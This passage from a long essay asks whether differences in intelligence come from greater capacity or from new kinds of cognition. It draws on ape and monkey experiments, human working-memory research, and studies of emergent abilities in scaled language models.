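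Their theory predicts that other species will partly succeed at tasks that supposedly require a uniquely human skill, and that people will do better than other species even at simple tasks that require no such skill. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique*, Cantlon said Darwin was right that the differences between humans and other animals are a matter of degree, but that in cognition "those differences in degree lead to differences in the kind".

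The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Penn and colleagues accept that all biological differences are ultimately a matter of degree and that the human mind evolved in small steps. But they think those steps added a new system for handling roles and relations, while Cantlon and Piantadosi think the steps added more of what apes already had.

### How people and animals do on simple tasks

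Cantlon and Piantadosi collected results from many older experiments, including these:

| Task | Other animals | People |
|---|---|---|
| Find food under the odd one out of three objects | Chimpanzees reached 90% accuracy in 2,208 trials and monkeys in 3,508. Cats and raccoons were still guessing after 4,800. | Children aged 3 to 5 took about 203 trials, and six-year-olds about 96. |
| Tap a series of locations in the order shown | Baboons beat chance only with three or four locations. | Adults beat chance with up to six. |
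| Tell two sequences apart | Macaques took 400 trials to reach 90% accuracy. | Adults took 30. |
| Remember pictures | Baboons took three to five years to learn 3,500 to 5,000. | Adults learnt more than 2,500 in about five hours. |
| Copy the solution to a puzzle box | Some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys copied solutions with one or two stages. | Only children, aged 3 to 4, copied the three-stage solution. |

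People did better on every task, though none of the tasks involves grammar or analogy. The capacity theory predicts this result. If humans differed from other animals only in having a single special skill, it's not obvious why they would be better at remembering pictures.

The sizes of the gaps are harder to interpret. Chimpanzees needed about eleven times as many trials as young children to learn the odd-one-out rule, while people's tapping sequences were only about one and a half times as long as the baboons'. If one general capacity explains both results, it isn't clear which ratio measures it. Cantlon and Piantadosi admit that capacity is difficult to measure directly, and warn that species may differ in how motivated they are and in whether they favour speed or accuracy.

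The children had other advantages too. By the age of three, a child has usually heard the word "different" and played sorting games, so she has some practice with the idea before her 203 trials begin. On the puzzle box, children could draw on language and on years of learning from adults. The results show how well each species performs with its usual upbringing, but they don't measure its brain's capacity.

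In most of these tasks, the animals lag behind humans but don't clearly think in a different way. A chimpanzee that needs 2,208 trials to master the odd-one-out problem can then do what the child does. Reversal learning provides better evidence of a difference in kind. An animal learns that there is food under object A and none under object B, and then the experimenter moves the food to B. After enough reversals, apes learn a general rule, roughly "if your choice stops being rewarded, change it". They then know to switch after a single failure. Prosimians, the group that includes lemurs, tend to learn each reversal as if it were a new problem.

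The ape has learned something that works on any pair of objects, while the prosimian has learned only its latest association. This is close to the difference between understanding a pattern and memorising an answer. But apes share this ability with people, so it can't explain why apes don't do science.

Slow learning doesn't fully explain the prosimians' failure either. Cantlon and Piantadosi report that lemurs learn the initial associations quickly and are slow only at reversals. The lemurs may have trouble giving up a choice that used to work, which is a problem of self-control as much as of memory. The theory includes self-control in general capacity, but saying that people have more capacity explains less when the term covers more abilities.

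### The chimpanzee numeral task

Chimpanzees have sometimes seemed to have better memories than people. In the best-known experiment, numerals between 1 and 9 flashed up on a touchscreen, and the chimpanzee had to press the places where the numerals had been, in numerical order. After a year of practice, about 10,000 trials in all, the chimpanzees got 65 per cent right with six numerals, while people got 80 per cent, according to Cantlon and Piantadosi. With five numerals, the chimpanzees were generally within the human range.

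A young chimpanzee, Ayumu, became famous for beating university students at a memory task in which five numerals appeared for about a fifth of a second. But Ayumu had practised far more than the students, which explains his apparent superiority. In 2009 the psychologists Alan Silberberg and David Kearns gave two people extended practice on the same task, and both people became as accurate as Ayumu.

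Practice can therefore change a memory score enough to reverse a comparison between species, so a species' score isn't a fixed measure of its memory. This doesn't undermine the odd-one-out result, because the chimpanzees had far more practice on that task than the children and still did worse.

The result also poses a problem for the capacity theory. A chimpanzee that remembers where five numerals were seems to reach the threshold of four or five items in Cantlon and Piantadosi's rule-learning model, but chimpanzees don't learn grammar.

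The theory's defenders could reply that the chimpanzees needed a year of training to do this with one familiar set of symbols, and that they usually do much worse. In a card game where players find matching pairs by turning over two cards at a time, chimpanzees and macaques struggled to track even four cards, while people could manage more than twelve. This reply is reasonable, but it shows that the number of items a mind can hold isn't enough to explain the difference, because it also matters whether the mind can use that memory for unfamiliar material.

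### What tokens did for chimpanzees

The most interesting results come from relational matching, a test of whether an animal can grasp relations between relations. The animal sees a sample pair and has to choose which of two other pairs matches it. If the sample is two identical objects, AA, the right choice is BB rather than CD. If the sample is two different objects, EF, the right choice is GH rather than JJ. The right answer shares no objects with the sample, so the animal can't succeed by looking for an object from the sample.

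In the early 1980s the psychologist David Premack reported that only chimpanzees with language training could judge whether two relations were the same. *Language-naive chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) judge relations between relations* (Thompson, Oden and Boysen, 1997) showed that language training wasn't necessary. The chimpanzees in this study had none, but they had experience with tokens, arbitrary objects that consistently stood for abstract relations such as "same" and "different". They succeeded at the task, and the researchers found no evidence that they had done so by learning associations between particular objects. The researchers concluded that Premack's chimpanzees had probably benefited from tokens rather than from language itself.

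Chimpanzees without tokens seem to notice these relations. In tests that record which objects they look at or handle longest, they react when a pair of identical objects follows a pair of different ones. But they lack a way to use the relation to make a choice. A token may provide this by turning each pair into a single item. A chimpanzee that mentally labels AA as "same" and BB as "same" only has to match two labels instead of keeping track of four objects. Cantlon and Piantadosi think symbols help any species through this kind of chunking, which makes demanding problems small enough for its memory.

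If they are right, the chimpanzees overcame what looked like a qualitative limit by learning to use a simple tool, the tokens, with no change to how their brains were built. But people had to make the tokens and teach the chimpanzees to use them. Bostrom imagined problems that need representations too deep for people to find or use. The tokens suggest that a species may be able to use a way of representing a problem that it would never have invented.

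However, tokens aren't always necessary. Penn and colleagues mention three orangutans and a gorilla that passed a relational matching test using pairs of objects, without any symbol training, and crows have also passed such tests. Tokens may help some animals gain an ability that others can gain without them.

### Did the chimpanzees understand "same"?

Penn and colleagues doubt that relational matching tests the understanding of relations. An animal could pass without a concept of sameness by judging how varied each display looks and choosing the one that is about as varied as the sample. On a standard measure of variety, two identical icons score 0, two different icons score 1, and sixteen different icons score 4.

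An experiment with two baboons and two people supports this suspicion. All four learnt to match displays of sixteen icons, which were either all alike or all different. Reducing the sample to two icons made almost no difference to the people. The baboons still did well when the two icons were the same, but fell to chance when they were different. One would expect this of an animal that judges variety. Identical icons score 0 for variety, two different icons score 1 and sixteen different icons score 4, and a score of 1 is much harder than a score of 4 to tell from 0.

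The psychologists Dedre Gentner and Stella Christie objected that variety can't explain success with pairs. Penn and colleagues answered that pairs still differ slightly in variety, and that tokens may just train an animal to notice small differences. The test therefore can't establish whether the chimpanzees understood the relation, since they could get the same score by understanding it or by noticing small differences in variety.

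How far an animal can apply an idea to new situations is a better guide. In another experiment, baboons learnt to judge whether two objects were physically the same, and separately learnt to sort objects into food and non-food. They then had to treat two objects as "the same" if both were food or both were not. They needed an average of 14,576 more trials to reach 80 per cent correct with new pairs. Someone who understood the general idea of sameness would need only a short explanation, but no one could explain the task to the baboons.

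The strongest claim that an animal can draw analogies rests on Premack's chimpanzee Sarah. In 1981 her trainers reported that she recognised that a padlock is to a key as a tin can is to a can opener. Nobody has repeated this result, with Sarah or any other animal. In later tests with geometric shapes, she turned out to be counting how many features differed within each pair. She treated a pair that differed in colour and shape as equivalent to one that differed in size and shading, because each had two differences. Penn and colleagues reasonably conclude that one unrepeated experiment is weak evidence that apes can draw analogies.

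Chimpanzees also had trouble with scale models. Seven of them watched an experimenter hide a miniature drink can in a model of their enclosure, then looked for the real can in the real enclosure. Six did better than chance when the hiding places looked different from one another. When the hiding places looked identical and could be told apart only by position, two of the seven succeeded. Those two might have memorised which place in the model went with which real place, because the places never changed. Children manage the task with identical hiding places by the age of five.

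### Evidence from language and nested patterns

One study favours the capacity theory because it shows a limit to an ape's understanding. The researchers gave a child and a bonobo similar experience of spoken English and of a keyboard with symbols for words. Over nine months of testing, the child's average utterance grew from 1.91 units of meaning to 3.19, while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.15.

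The bonobo understood much more language than he produced. He could tell "Put some water in the coke" from the same sentence with the drinks swapped, so he was sensitive to which drink played which role. But he struggled with requests like "Give the peas and the sweet potatoes to Kelly". That request adds one more thing to remember but no unfamiliar type of relation. Cantlon and Piantadosi conclude that the main limit on his language was the number of things he could keep in mind at once.

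Penn and colleagues would not accept that the bonobo had mastered roles in the human sense. They agree that trained animals pick up some sensitivity to word order, but point out that no animal has mastered grammar despite decades of training projects. The study shows that memory was one obstacle for the bonobo, but not that he would have learned grammar with a larger memory.

Another experiment used sequences of symbols that could be nested, like one pair of brackets inside another. Adults and children in the United States, and adults from an Indigenous group in the Amazon, tended to apply the nested pattern to new symbols. Children with larger working memories were more likely to use the pattern. Macaques applied it to new symbols only after extra training. Crows later did at least as well as the macaques.

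Birds and mammals evolved separately for some 300 million years and their brains have very different layouts, but crows pack in neurons about as densely as monkeys. Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that this similar density explains why crows and monkeys perform so similarly on many tasks. The comparison is some of their best evidence because it partly separates the number of neurons from the way primate brains arrange them. But it concerns what monkeys and crows have in common, while the dispute is over the step from apes to humans.

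### Everything changed at once

The main difficulty for both accounts is that our ancestors changed in many ways at once. Their brains grew, their childhoods became longer, and they acquired language and a culture that preserves discoveries. Each change probably encouraged the others. To isolate the effect of capacity, a researcher would need apes with a human-sized capacity but no language or culture, or people with culture but only an ape's capacity, and neither group exists.

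The size of the gap between human and animal minds doesn't help decide whether the difference is quantitative or qualitative. Suddendorf (2008), in *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies*, points out that human minds look so distinct because all our closest relatives have died out. Penn and colleagues agree that there would be no gap if every creature that ever lived were still alive. Tests on a living *Homo erectus*, whose brain was between a chimpanzee's and ours in size, might show whether reasoning about relations improved gradually as brains grew.

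Some critics think the important changes happened outside the brain. Lupyan, in *Taking symbols for granted*, asks whether external symbol systems produced the discontinuity. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, suggests that animals might reason better about relations if they had the early experiences that prepare children for it, though nobody yet knows what those experiences are. The psychologists Michael Tomasello and Hannes Rakoczy think a child who survived alone on a desert island would grow up with mental skills not very different from an ape's.

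Penn and colleagues reply that apes still do not think like people after years of symbol training and human company. They also cite a man who could no longer use sentences after brain damage but still managed his family's finances and passed tests of causal reasoning. Deaf children who grow up without a sign language sometimes invent gestures with a structure of their own.

These cases show that a person can reason without using language at the time, but they don't show that language was unnecessary for developing the ability. The man had used language all his life before his illness. Gentner and Christie note that the gestures deaf children invent are weakest in words for relations, which should matter most to Penn and colleagues. The failure of the ape projects is stronger evidence. It shows that human brains differ from ape brains in some important way, though the difference could be one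 of capacity.

Bostrom points out that some large animals have more raw computing power than people, which challenges the capacity theory. Cantlon and Piantadosi can answer that by capacity they mean the number of neurons in the cortex and how densely those neurons are packed, rather than the size of the brain. They would still need to show that humans rank above elephants and whales on this measure, and that understanding across these species follows the same order.

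They also restrict their theory to differences between species, and write that differences in intelligence among people may have other causes. So even if they are right about apes, it doesn't follow that a person with twice the usual memory would form concepts that other people can't.

### What the two accounts imply for the fast dog

By Cantlon and Piantadosi's definition, speeding up a dog's brain a million times would increase its capacity, because it would process more information per second. But their explanation of how capacity leads to new abilities depends mostly on how many items a mind can hold at once, which speed doesn't change. The dog's memories would also fade a million times faster. So on their theory, Vinge's dog would probably not gain new abilities.

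Faster thinking makes up for slow learning only if the animal would eventually have found the rule. A chimpanzee that thought eleven times faster would learn the odd-one-out rule in about as many minutes as a young child. A lemur that thought eleven times faster would adapt to each reversal sooner, but it would still start again each time.

The two accounts have different implications for a dog with a bigger memory. If Cantlon and Piantadosi are right, enough extra capacity might let it form rules that ordinary dogs can't, without any new type of circuit, though it would probably also need language and teachers to get as far as a human. If Penn and colleagues are right, the dog would remember far more of what it had seen and smelt, but it couldn't reason about relations between relations without a new system for doing so.

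Applying either account to a superintelligence requires a further assumption. The extra capacity that separated humans from apes came with language and, much later, writing, which let people work around many of their remaining limits. Apes had no such tools until people supplied them. A machine with a thousand times our capacity might therefore have a smaller advantage over people than people have over apes, because people would have paper, computers and one another's help. If the decisive change was a new system for relations, a machine would need another innovation of that type to surpass people in the same way, and the animal experiments don't show what that could be.

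## Studies of children, adults and people with exceptional memory

Comparisons between species can't separate the effects of capacity from those of language and culture. Comparing people avoids part of this problem, because nearly everyone grows up with a language and teachers, but people still differ in how much they can hold in mind. Children hold less than adults, a few adults have extraordinary memories, and training can raise scores on memory tests. If extra capacity is enough to produce new understanding, it should sometimes do so in these cases.

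### How many variables people can relate at once

Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, proposed measuring a mind's capacity by the number of variables it can relate at once, which they call relational complexity, instead of the number of items it can store. "Larger than" relates two things. Speed, distance and time are three related quantities, and a person considers them all together when they see that covering the same distance in half the time doubles the speed. A proportion such as 3/6 = 4/8 relates four numbers, because changing any one of them can make it false.

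On this measure, a task is as complex as its hardest step when done by the easiest method available to people. A long task can therefore be simple. For example, counting a box of peas takes many steps, but each step requires relating only a few things.

This helps explain why chimpanzees could remember where five numerals had been but can't learn grammar. A chimpanzee can press five places in sequence without relating all five at once. Halford and colleagues estimate that chimpanzees can relate two variables at once and adult humans about four.

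Readers can feel the limit in one of their test sentences, "The clown that the teacher that the actor liked watched laughed". The reader has to work out who did what to whom for all three verbs together. In one experiment, 88 per cent of the judgements that a sentence was incomprehensible were about sentences with five roles to fill, and nearly all of those sentences were nested like this one. "The actor liked the teacher, who watched the clown, who laughed" describes the same events and is easy, because the reader can finish with each verb before starting the next.

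### A four-way interaction

Graeme Halford, Rosemary Baker, Julie McCredden and John Bain tested the limit in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005) with 30 academics and graduate students who were used to reading statistical data. The participants looked at bar graphs of made-up data and completed sentences describing the graphs. Each graph showed an interaction, in which the effect of one variable depends on others.

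Suppose people rate cakes that are fresh or frozen, chocolate or carrot, iced or plain, and rich or low-fat. The first two columns of figures show how many points higher they rate the fresh version of each cake than the frozen one.

| Cake | Chocolate | Carrot | Rise from chocolate to carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, plain | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Rich, iced | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Low-fat, plain | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Low-fat, iced | 3 | 8 | 5 |

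People's preference for fresh cakes is stronger for carrot cakes than for chocolate ones, which is a two-way interaction between freshness and flavour. This difference between the flavours is larger when the cakes are iced, which makes the interaction three-way. Icing increases the difference more in low-fat cakes (from 1 to 5) than in rich ones (from 2 to 4), which makes the interaction four-way. Most people will lose track if they look away from the table and try to explain how richness changes the effect of icing on the effect of flavour on the preference for fresh cakes. With a fifth variable, such as the buyer's age, they would also have to consider whether that whole pattern differs between children and adults.

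Halford's participants were significantly slower and less accurate with four-way interactions than with three-way ones, and they did no better than chance with five-way interactions. The University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005) reports a typical comment: "Everything fell apart and I had to go back".

In *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration*, Du and Sun (2022) gave problems of this type to 86 students, most of whom knew little about interactions beforehand. Each problem had four possible answers, so guessing would get 25 per cent right on average.

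| Problem | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate two-way interactions | 92% | 24 seconds |
| One three-way interaction | 84% | 36 seconds |
| Two separate three-way interactions | 84% | 52 seconds |
| One four-way interaction | 72% | 65 seconds |

The last two rows make the fairest comparison, because those problems had similar numbers of bars and words. The students did worse on the four-way problems because they had to combine more variables. But 72 per cent is far above chance, so a four-way interaction is hard for most people but not impossible. Halford and colleagues call four a "soft limit".

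The exact number depends on what one counts. In 1998 Halford's team counted the outcome as a variable, so a three-way interaction had four variables. The cake problems treat "the preference for fresh cakes" as a single unit, so a four-way interaction also counts as four. Psychologists similarly disagree about the capacity of working memory. *The Magical Mystery Four* puts the central store at three to five meaningful items in young adults, while Juan Pascual-Leone's theory allows about seven. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, gave the same people a test from each approach, and the results differed by about one item when brief displays left no time for chunking. They think both tests measure the same capacity, but that in one of them the procedure for doing the task takes up a unit.

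### Getting round the limit

Anyone with the table of cakes can find the four-way interaction by subtracting two numbers at a time, without relating four variables at once. Eight subtractions on the 16 original ratings give the preferences, four more give the rises, two give the effects of icing and one compares those effects. The same method takes 31 subtractions for a five-way interaction and 1,023 for a ten-way one. The result is a single number that shows how large the interaction is, and someone could calculate it correctly without understanding the cake buyers' behaviour.

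Chunking is another way around the limit. A speedometer combines distance and time into one quantity, speed. Acceleration relates two speeds and a time. Once physics students can treat acceleration as a single chunk too, they can relate it to mass and reason about force, although force ultimately depends on more than four quantities.

The drawback of chunking is that a person can't use the relations inside a chunk while it stays packed. For example, a driver can't tell from the position of her speedometer's needle how her speed would change if the same trip took twice as long. To work that out, she has to think about distance and time again. This limitation is usually temporary, because she can unpack one chunk while leaving the others packed. It would be more serious if an explanation depended on relations between the contents of many chunks at once.

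Halford and colleagues give a test for whether a relation can be split up without losing information. Suppose John plays tennis at the school and football at the park, and Mark plays football at the park. Two lists can record all of this, one of who plays which game and one of where people play each game. Now suppose Mark also starts playing football at the school. Anyone who combined the updated lists would wrongly conclude that John might play football there too. A correct record now has to keep player, game and place together.

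A relation between fifty variables could be similarly hard to split. People could write it down and look up any case, but might never see a pattern in it. The example shows that such relations are possible, but not that any important scientific explanation depends on one.

Halford and colleagues say the limit stops people from understanding a problem only when they can't chunk it or split it into steps. They add that planning how to split a problem requires some grasp of how its parts are related. If the problem is too complex for that, someone else has to teach the method. A limit on capacity may therefore restrict what people can discover more than what they can learn. A system with a larger capacity might find methods that people could use but would not have invented, as people did for the chimpanzees that used tokens.

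In the University of Queensland release, Halford made the stronger claim that people could not understand a five-dimensional world. His experiment doesn't show this. People can work out how many corners a five-dimensional cube has without relating five variables at once, just as with the four-dimensional cube.

### Growing memory and stages of reasoning

The psychologist Jean Piaget thought that children's reasoning develops in stages. The neo-Piagetians kept the idea of stages but explained them partly by the growth of working memory. In Pascual-Leone's version, which Morra and colleagues describe, a child of about three can keep one unit active. This capacity grows by about one unit every two years, possibly reaching seven in adolescence.

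Robbie Case proposed four main stages of development, each with smaller steps that require a child to hold one, two, three and then four items in short-term memory. The child starts again at one at each new main stage, because a task that used to take four items now takes one. Case's theory therefore relies on something like chunking as well as growth in short-term memory.

In Halford's simpler account, typical children can relate two variables at about two years old, three at about five, and four at about eleven. The best evidence comes from experiments that change the number of relations and keep the rest of the task similar. In one, children learn that a red block goes above a green one and a green block above a blue one. They can build the tower by placing one pair at a time, but to predict whether red or blue will end up higher, they have to combine both pairs. Children under five nearly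 always succeed when they can deal with one pair at a time, but rarely when they have to combine two.

In 1993 Halford also published predictions, not yet tested, that two- and three-year-olds could compare either the weights on the two sides of a balance scale or their distances from the centre, but could not take both into account. Other theories predicted that children would manage even the simple comparisons only at a later age. Experiments confirmed Halford's predictions.

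Usha Goswami reported evidence against these ages in 1995. She asked children to match the smallest, middle or largest of three cups to the corresponding cup in another set, which seems to require relating three sizes. Three-year-olds got 70 per cent right and four-year-olds 86 per cent. Halford and colleagues calculated that a child who picked the cup closest in size would get 78 per cent. This strategy explains the three-year-olds' score, but it is unclear whether it also explains the four-year-olds' score.

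Children also learn a lot between the ages of two and eleven, and their brains change in other ways. The studies show that capacity and reasoning grow together, which makes it plausible that one helps the other. Halford and colleagues say that greater capacity makes a child able to learn concepts but doesn't supply them.

### How children learn exact numbers

The Harvard psychologist Susan Carey thinks that children sometimes acquire concepts that differ in kind from those they had before. In *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, Carey (2014) accepts that infants start with rich concepts, but argues that "radical discontinuities" separate these from later ones. She thinks symbols help children acquire the new concepts.

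Her best-known example is exact number, which psychologists study by asking children to hand over a certain number of toys. As *Introducing Mr. Three* describes, many children can recite "one, two, three" at about two years old without knowing what the words mean. They first learn to give exactly one toy when asked for one, but can't yet give the right amount for larger numbers. After a long delay they learn "two", and later "three" and sometimes "four". Then they realise that counting shows how many objects are in any group.

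*Absence perception and the philosophy of zero* outlines Carey's explanation of how children learn what number words mean. A child first learns the words as a meaningless list, like "eeny, meeny, miny, moe". She learns the meanings of the first few from groups small enough to take in at a glance. She then notices that moving to the next word in the list corresponds to adding one object, and applies this to all the later words. She can't see at a glance that there are seventeen toys, but the word's fixed place in the list gives "seventeen" an exact meaning.

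Growing capacity can't fully explain this step, because no child's working memory expands from four items to seventeen. But it could still help a child compare the order of the words with the sizes of the groups. Cantlon and Piantadosi, who attribute distinctively human thought to greater capacity, say their theory builds on such accounts.

The change may also be less sudden than it looks. *Unpacking Number Word Comprehension in Early Childhood* describes studies in which children had partial knowledge of the next number before they could reliably hand over that many objects.

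Adults without number words provide another test, because they have an adult's capacity. Speakers of Pirahã, an Amazonian language, have no words for exact numbers. In 2008 Michael Frank and colleagues found that these speakers could match a row of objects one for one while they could see it, but made mistakes with larger numbers when they had to remember it. They seemed to understand that two groups could match exactly, but lacked a way to keep the number in mind. If so, number words may work partly by making up for a small memory.

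### Fodor's argument that learning adds nothing new

Fodor, who held that every finite mind has thoughts it can't think, also denied that anyone can learn a truly new concept. In his view, learning a concept means guessing what it is and testing the guess. A child might guess that a square is a figure with four equal sides and four equal angles, but only if she already has the concepts of a side, an angle and equality. Learning "square" then gives her a shorter way to think something she could already think.

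A basic concept isn't made of simpler ones, so a child would need to have it already to make the right guess. Fodor concluded that basic concepts must be innate. According to lecture notes from the University of Warwick, he also held that the concepts people express with single words are basic. Critics pointed out that, if so, people would be born with the concept of a carburettor.

If Fodor is right, extra speed and memory would let a mind, even a superintelligence, form longer combinations of its concepts, but it could never learn a new basic concept.

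Carey replies that a basic concept, one not built from other concepts, need not be present from birth. In her account of counting, children first learn the number words only as an ordered list. They give the words meanings later, without defining them by combining concepts they already have. A defender of Fodor could ask how children can guess that each word stands for one more than the last unless they can already think "one more". Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Beyond the building blocks model*, agree with Carey that people can learn new basic concepts, but think people can also learn them without the process she describes.

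Fodor's conclusion would matter less than it seems to if a fixed set of basic concepts were enough for every thought, just as a computer's few basic operations are enough for every program. But in practice, a mind that can hold only four items at once couldn't use a thought made of a thousand basic concepts unless someone had grouped them into a few chunks. More working memory could therefore let a person think new thoughts even if she never learned a new basic concept.

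### People with exceptional memories

The Soviet neuropsychologist Alexander Luria studied a former journalist, Solomon Shereshevsky, for almost thirty years and described him in *The Mind of a Mnemonist*. Shereshevsky could learn a table of fifty digits in about three minutes and recall some lists more than fifteen years later. He turned each item into a vivid image and often placed the images along a street he knew.

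Shereshevsky's memory didn't make him good at noticing patterns. Luria gave him a table whose rows ran 1 2 3 4, then 2 3 4 5, then 3 4 5 6, and so on. He memorised it with images, as he would have memorised random digits, and didn't notice the rule. He also struggled with poetry and abstract writing, because each word called up an image that distracted him from the meaning. His images did help him with some puzzles he could picture.

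People with highly superior autobiographical memory can remember what they did on almost any date since their childhood. In 2006 Elizabeth Parker, Larry Cahill and James McGaugh described the first known case, a woman who had found it hard to memorise schoolwork and who did poorly on some tests of abstract thinking. In 2012 Aurora LePort and colleagues found that eleven people with this type of memory did about as well as other people on most standard memory tests.

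People with exceptional memory resemble Locke's Pascal more than his angels, because they can store far more than others but can't consider more at once. Their cases are good evidence that a larger long-term memory isn't enough for better understanding, but we can learn little from them about what a larger working memory would do.

### Attempts to train working memory

If greater working memory improves reasoning, people who train their working memory should become better at reasoning. Training studies seem to test this directly. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* (Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues, 2023) reviews the evidence. In many of the studies, people train by following two streams of items, such as positions on a screen and spoken letters, and reporting when an item matches the one a certain number of steps earlier.

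An early study found that people who did this training for between 8 and 19 days improved on reasoning tests. But it compared them with people who did no training, who may have had less reason to try hard. In a later study, some participants did an easier exercise that never became more difficult. After 20 days, the people who did the full exercise were 44 per cent better at it, but their reasoning had improved no more than anyone else's.

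In a meta-analysis of 87 studies, working-memory training raised scores by about 0.8 standard deviations on the trained tasks or very similar ones, and by about 0.3 on other tests of working memory. The average gain on tests of verbal and nonverbal ability, reading and arithmetic was below 0.1. *Is the Link from Working Memory to Analogy Causal?* found that people who had improved at working-memory exercises were no better at analogies.

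The small gains on other memory tests suggest that training barely increases working memory, so the training studies are weak evidence that working memory doesn't affect reasoning much. People may mostly be getting better at the exercise itself. In a 1980 study, a student practised remembering digits for more than 200 hours and increased the number he could recall from about seven to 79. He was a keen runner and had learnt to group the digits as running times. When the experimenters gave him letters instead, he could remember only about six.

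### What the link with reasoning shows

People with larger working memories tend to reason better. *Intelligence and Cognitive Development* credits Patrick Kyllonen and Raymond Christal with first proposing that the two abilities are very close. They reported correlations of 0.8 to 0.9. A later analysis of 86 samples found an average of 0.48. Methods that allow for errors in the individual tests give higher figures, such as 0.72 and 0.85. Hagemann and colleagues conclude that the two abilities share about 50 to 60 per cent of their variation.

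Even a correlation of 0.9 would not show that a larger working memory causes better reasoning. Some studies used arithmetic to test both abilities, so people who were good at arithmetic would do well on both tests. People who try harder may also do better on every test. Better reasoning could also raise memory scores, if good reasoners are quicker to find ways to chunk what they have to remember.

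Hagemann's team therefore ran an experiment. Sixty people solved puzzles by finding the missing piece of a pattern while doing one of four other tasks. Tasks that occupied the part of working memory that directs attention lowered their scores, and this accounted for 15 per cent of the variation between people. This is better evidence of a causal effect, because the experimenters controlled how much working memory each person had to spare. But it shows only that people reason worse when they have less to spare, not that they would reason better with more than they normally have. And someone who solves fewer puzzles while distracted still has all her concepts.

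All these studies also cover a narrow range of capacities. Most young adults can hold between three and five items, and even in Pascual-Leone's theory, an adult has only about seven times the capacity of a three-year-old. Yampolskiy imagined a machine that could hold a trillion items, and Bostrom's fastest brain copy would think a million times faster than a person. A much larger difference could have effects that no study of people would reveal, even if a difference of one or two items between people changes only their test scores.

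Nobody can yet run a direct test, which would involve increasing a person's working memory from four items to forty without changing her knowledge, and then checking whether she formed concepts that other people couldn't learn.

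## Experiments on AI models given more size or more time

Researchers can test the effects of capacity and speed more directly with AI models. They can build one design of neural network at several sizes, train each version on similar text, and compare the results. They can also give a single trained network more time by letting it write out longer reasoning or try the same problem repeatedly.

Developers measure a network's size by counting its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Larger networks usually also get more computation during training, so a larger network may do better because it can hold more or because it has learned more.

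### Abilities that appeared suddenly

As language models grow, their average error in predicting the next word falls smoothly. But *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of abilities at which smaller models did no better than chance and models past a certain size did much better. Wei's team called these abilities "emergent", borrowing an idea from the physicist Philip Anderson, and defined emergence as what happens when "quantitative changes in a system result in qualitative changes in behavior".

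Arithmetic was their best-known example. On one arithmetic test reported in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), a model with 6 billion parameters got 1 per cent right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent.

The dispute over wiring and capacity also arises with the Word in Context test, in which a model has to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 did no better than chance. Its developers thought its design might be to blame and suggested trying a network that reads text in both directions. But Google's PaLM, which had three times as many parameters and much the same design, later beat chance. GPT-3 had failed because it lacked size or training, not because it lacked a special circuit. Bostrom inferred from human deficits that some talents need special circuits, and this case shows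 how easily such an inference can be wrong.

Wei and colleagues also reported that asking a model to write out its steps improved its answers to maths word problems only if the model had more than roughly 100 billion parameters. The theorems about written steps apply to networks with suitable settings, and the smaller models evidently lacked those settings.

### How scoring can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model must write a ten-digit answer, and its chance of getting each digit right is p. If mistakes on different digits are independent, its chance of getting the whole answer right is p¹⁰.

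| Accuracy per digit | Wrong digits in an average answer | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 98% | 0.2 | 82% |

As accuracy per digit rises smoothly from 80 to 98 per cent, the share of fully correct answers goes from about 11 to 82 per cent. A model that gets half its digits right would probably score zero on a test of 100 questions, and a researcher might conclude that it couldn't add at all.

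Schaeffer's team checked this on GPT-3 models of different sizes. When they rescored the same answers by counting wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jump became a steady improvement. When they asked many more questions, even the smallest model got more answers entirely right than it would have by chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, they found that more than 92 per cent of the claimed jumps occurred under two scoring rules. One requires the answer to match exactly, and the other gives full marks if the model rates the correct option as most likely and no marks otherwise. The team also made image-processing networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing similarly strict rules.

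Wei and colleagues had already warned that scoring answers by exact match could hide gradual progress. They thought this didn't fully explain the jumps, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tests. But multiple-choice marking is all-or-nothing too. When Schaeffer's team scored Google's LaMDA models by how much probability they gave to the right option, the models' jumps on those tests disappeared.

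The strict score still measures something people care about, since a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. A model that gets each step of an argument right 98 per cent of the time completes a hundred steps without error only 13 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, it succeeds 90 per cent of the time. A small, smooth gain in reliability can therefore let a model solve long problems that it usually failed before, without giving it any new concept.

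### Later work on sudden changes

Averaging scores across easy and hard questions can also create a jump. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, grouped test questions by difficulty. As models grew, their scores on hard questions fell and then rose, while their scores on easy questions rose, fell and rose again. These trends cancelled out at first, so the average stayed flat. It rose sharply once scores on easy questions began their second rise. Wu and Lo used the separate curves to predict where the jump would come.

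*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proposes that anyone who claims a real jump should test the claim by scoring with partial credit, separating easy from hard questions, varying the wording, and looking for changes inside the network that come before the visible improvement.

Some sudden changes also appear on continuous measures. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) followed small models through five training runs. Several continuous measures shifted abruptly at about the same point, when the models went from producing fragments to composing longer words. The average length of their correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. The change was not visible in their overall prediction error, which fell smoothly throughout training.

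A strict score can make gradual progress look sudden. Schaeffer's team explained most of the early examples, but they didn't show that larger models never acquire new methods. An overall average can hide sudden changes, because a model might learn one new rule after another, each raising its average by a tiny amount.

### Many attempts against better training

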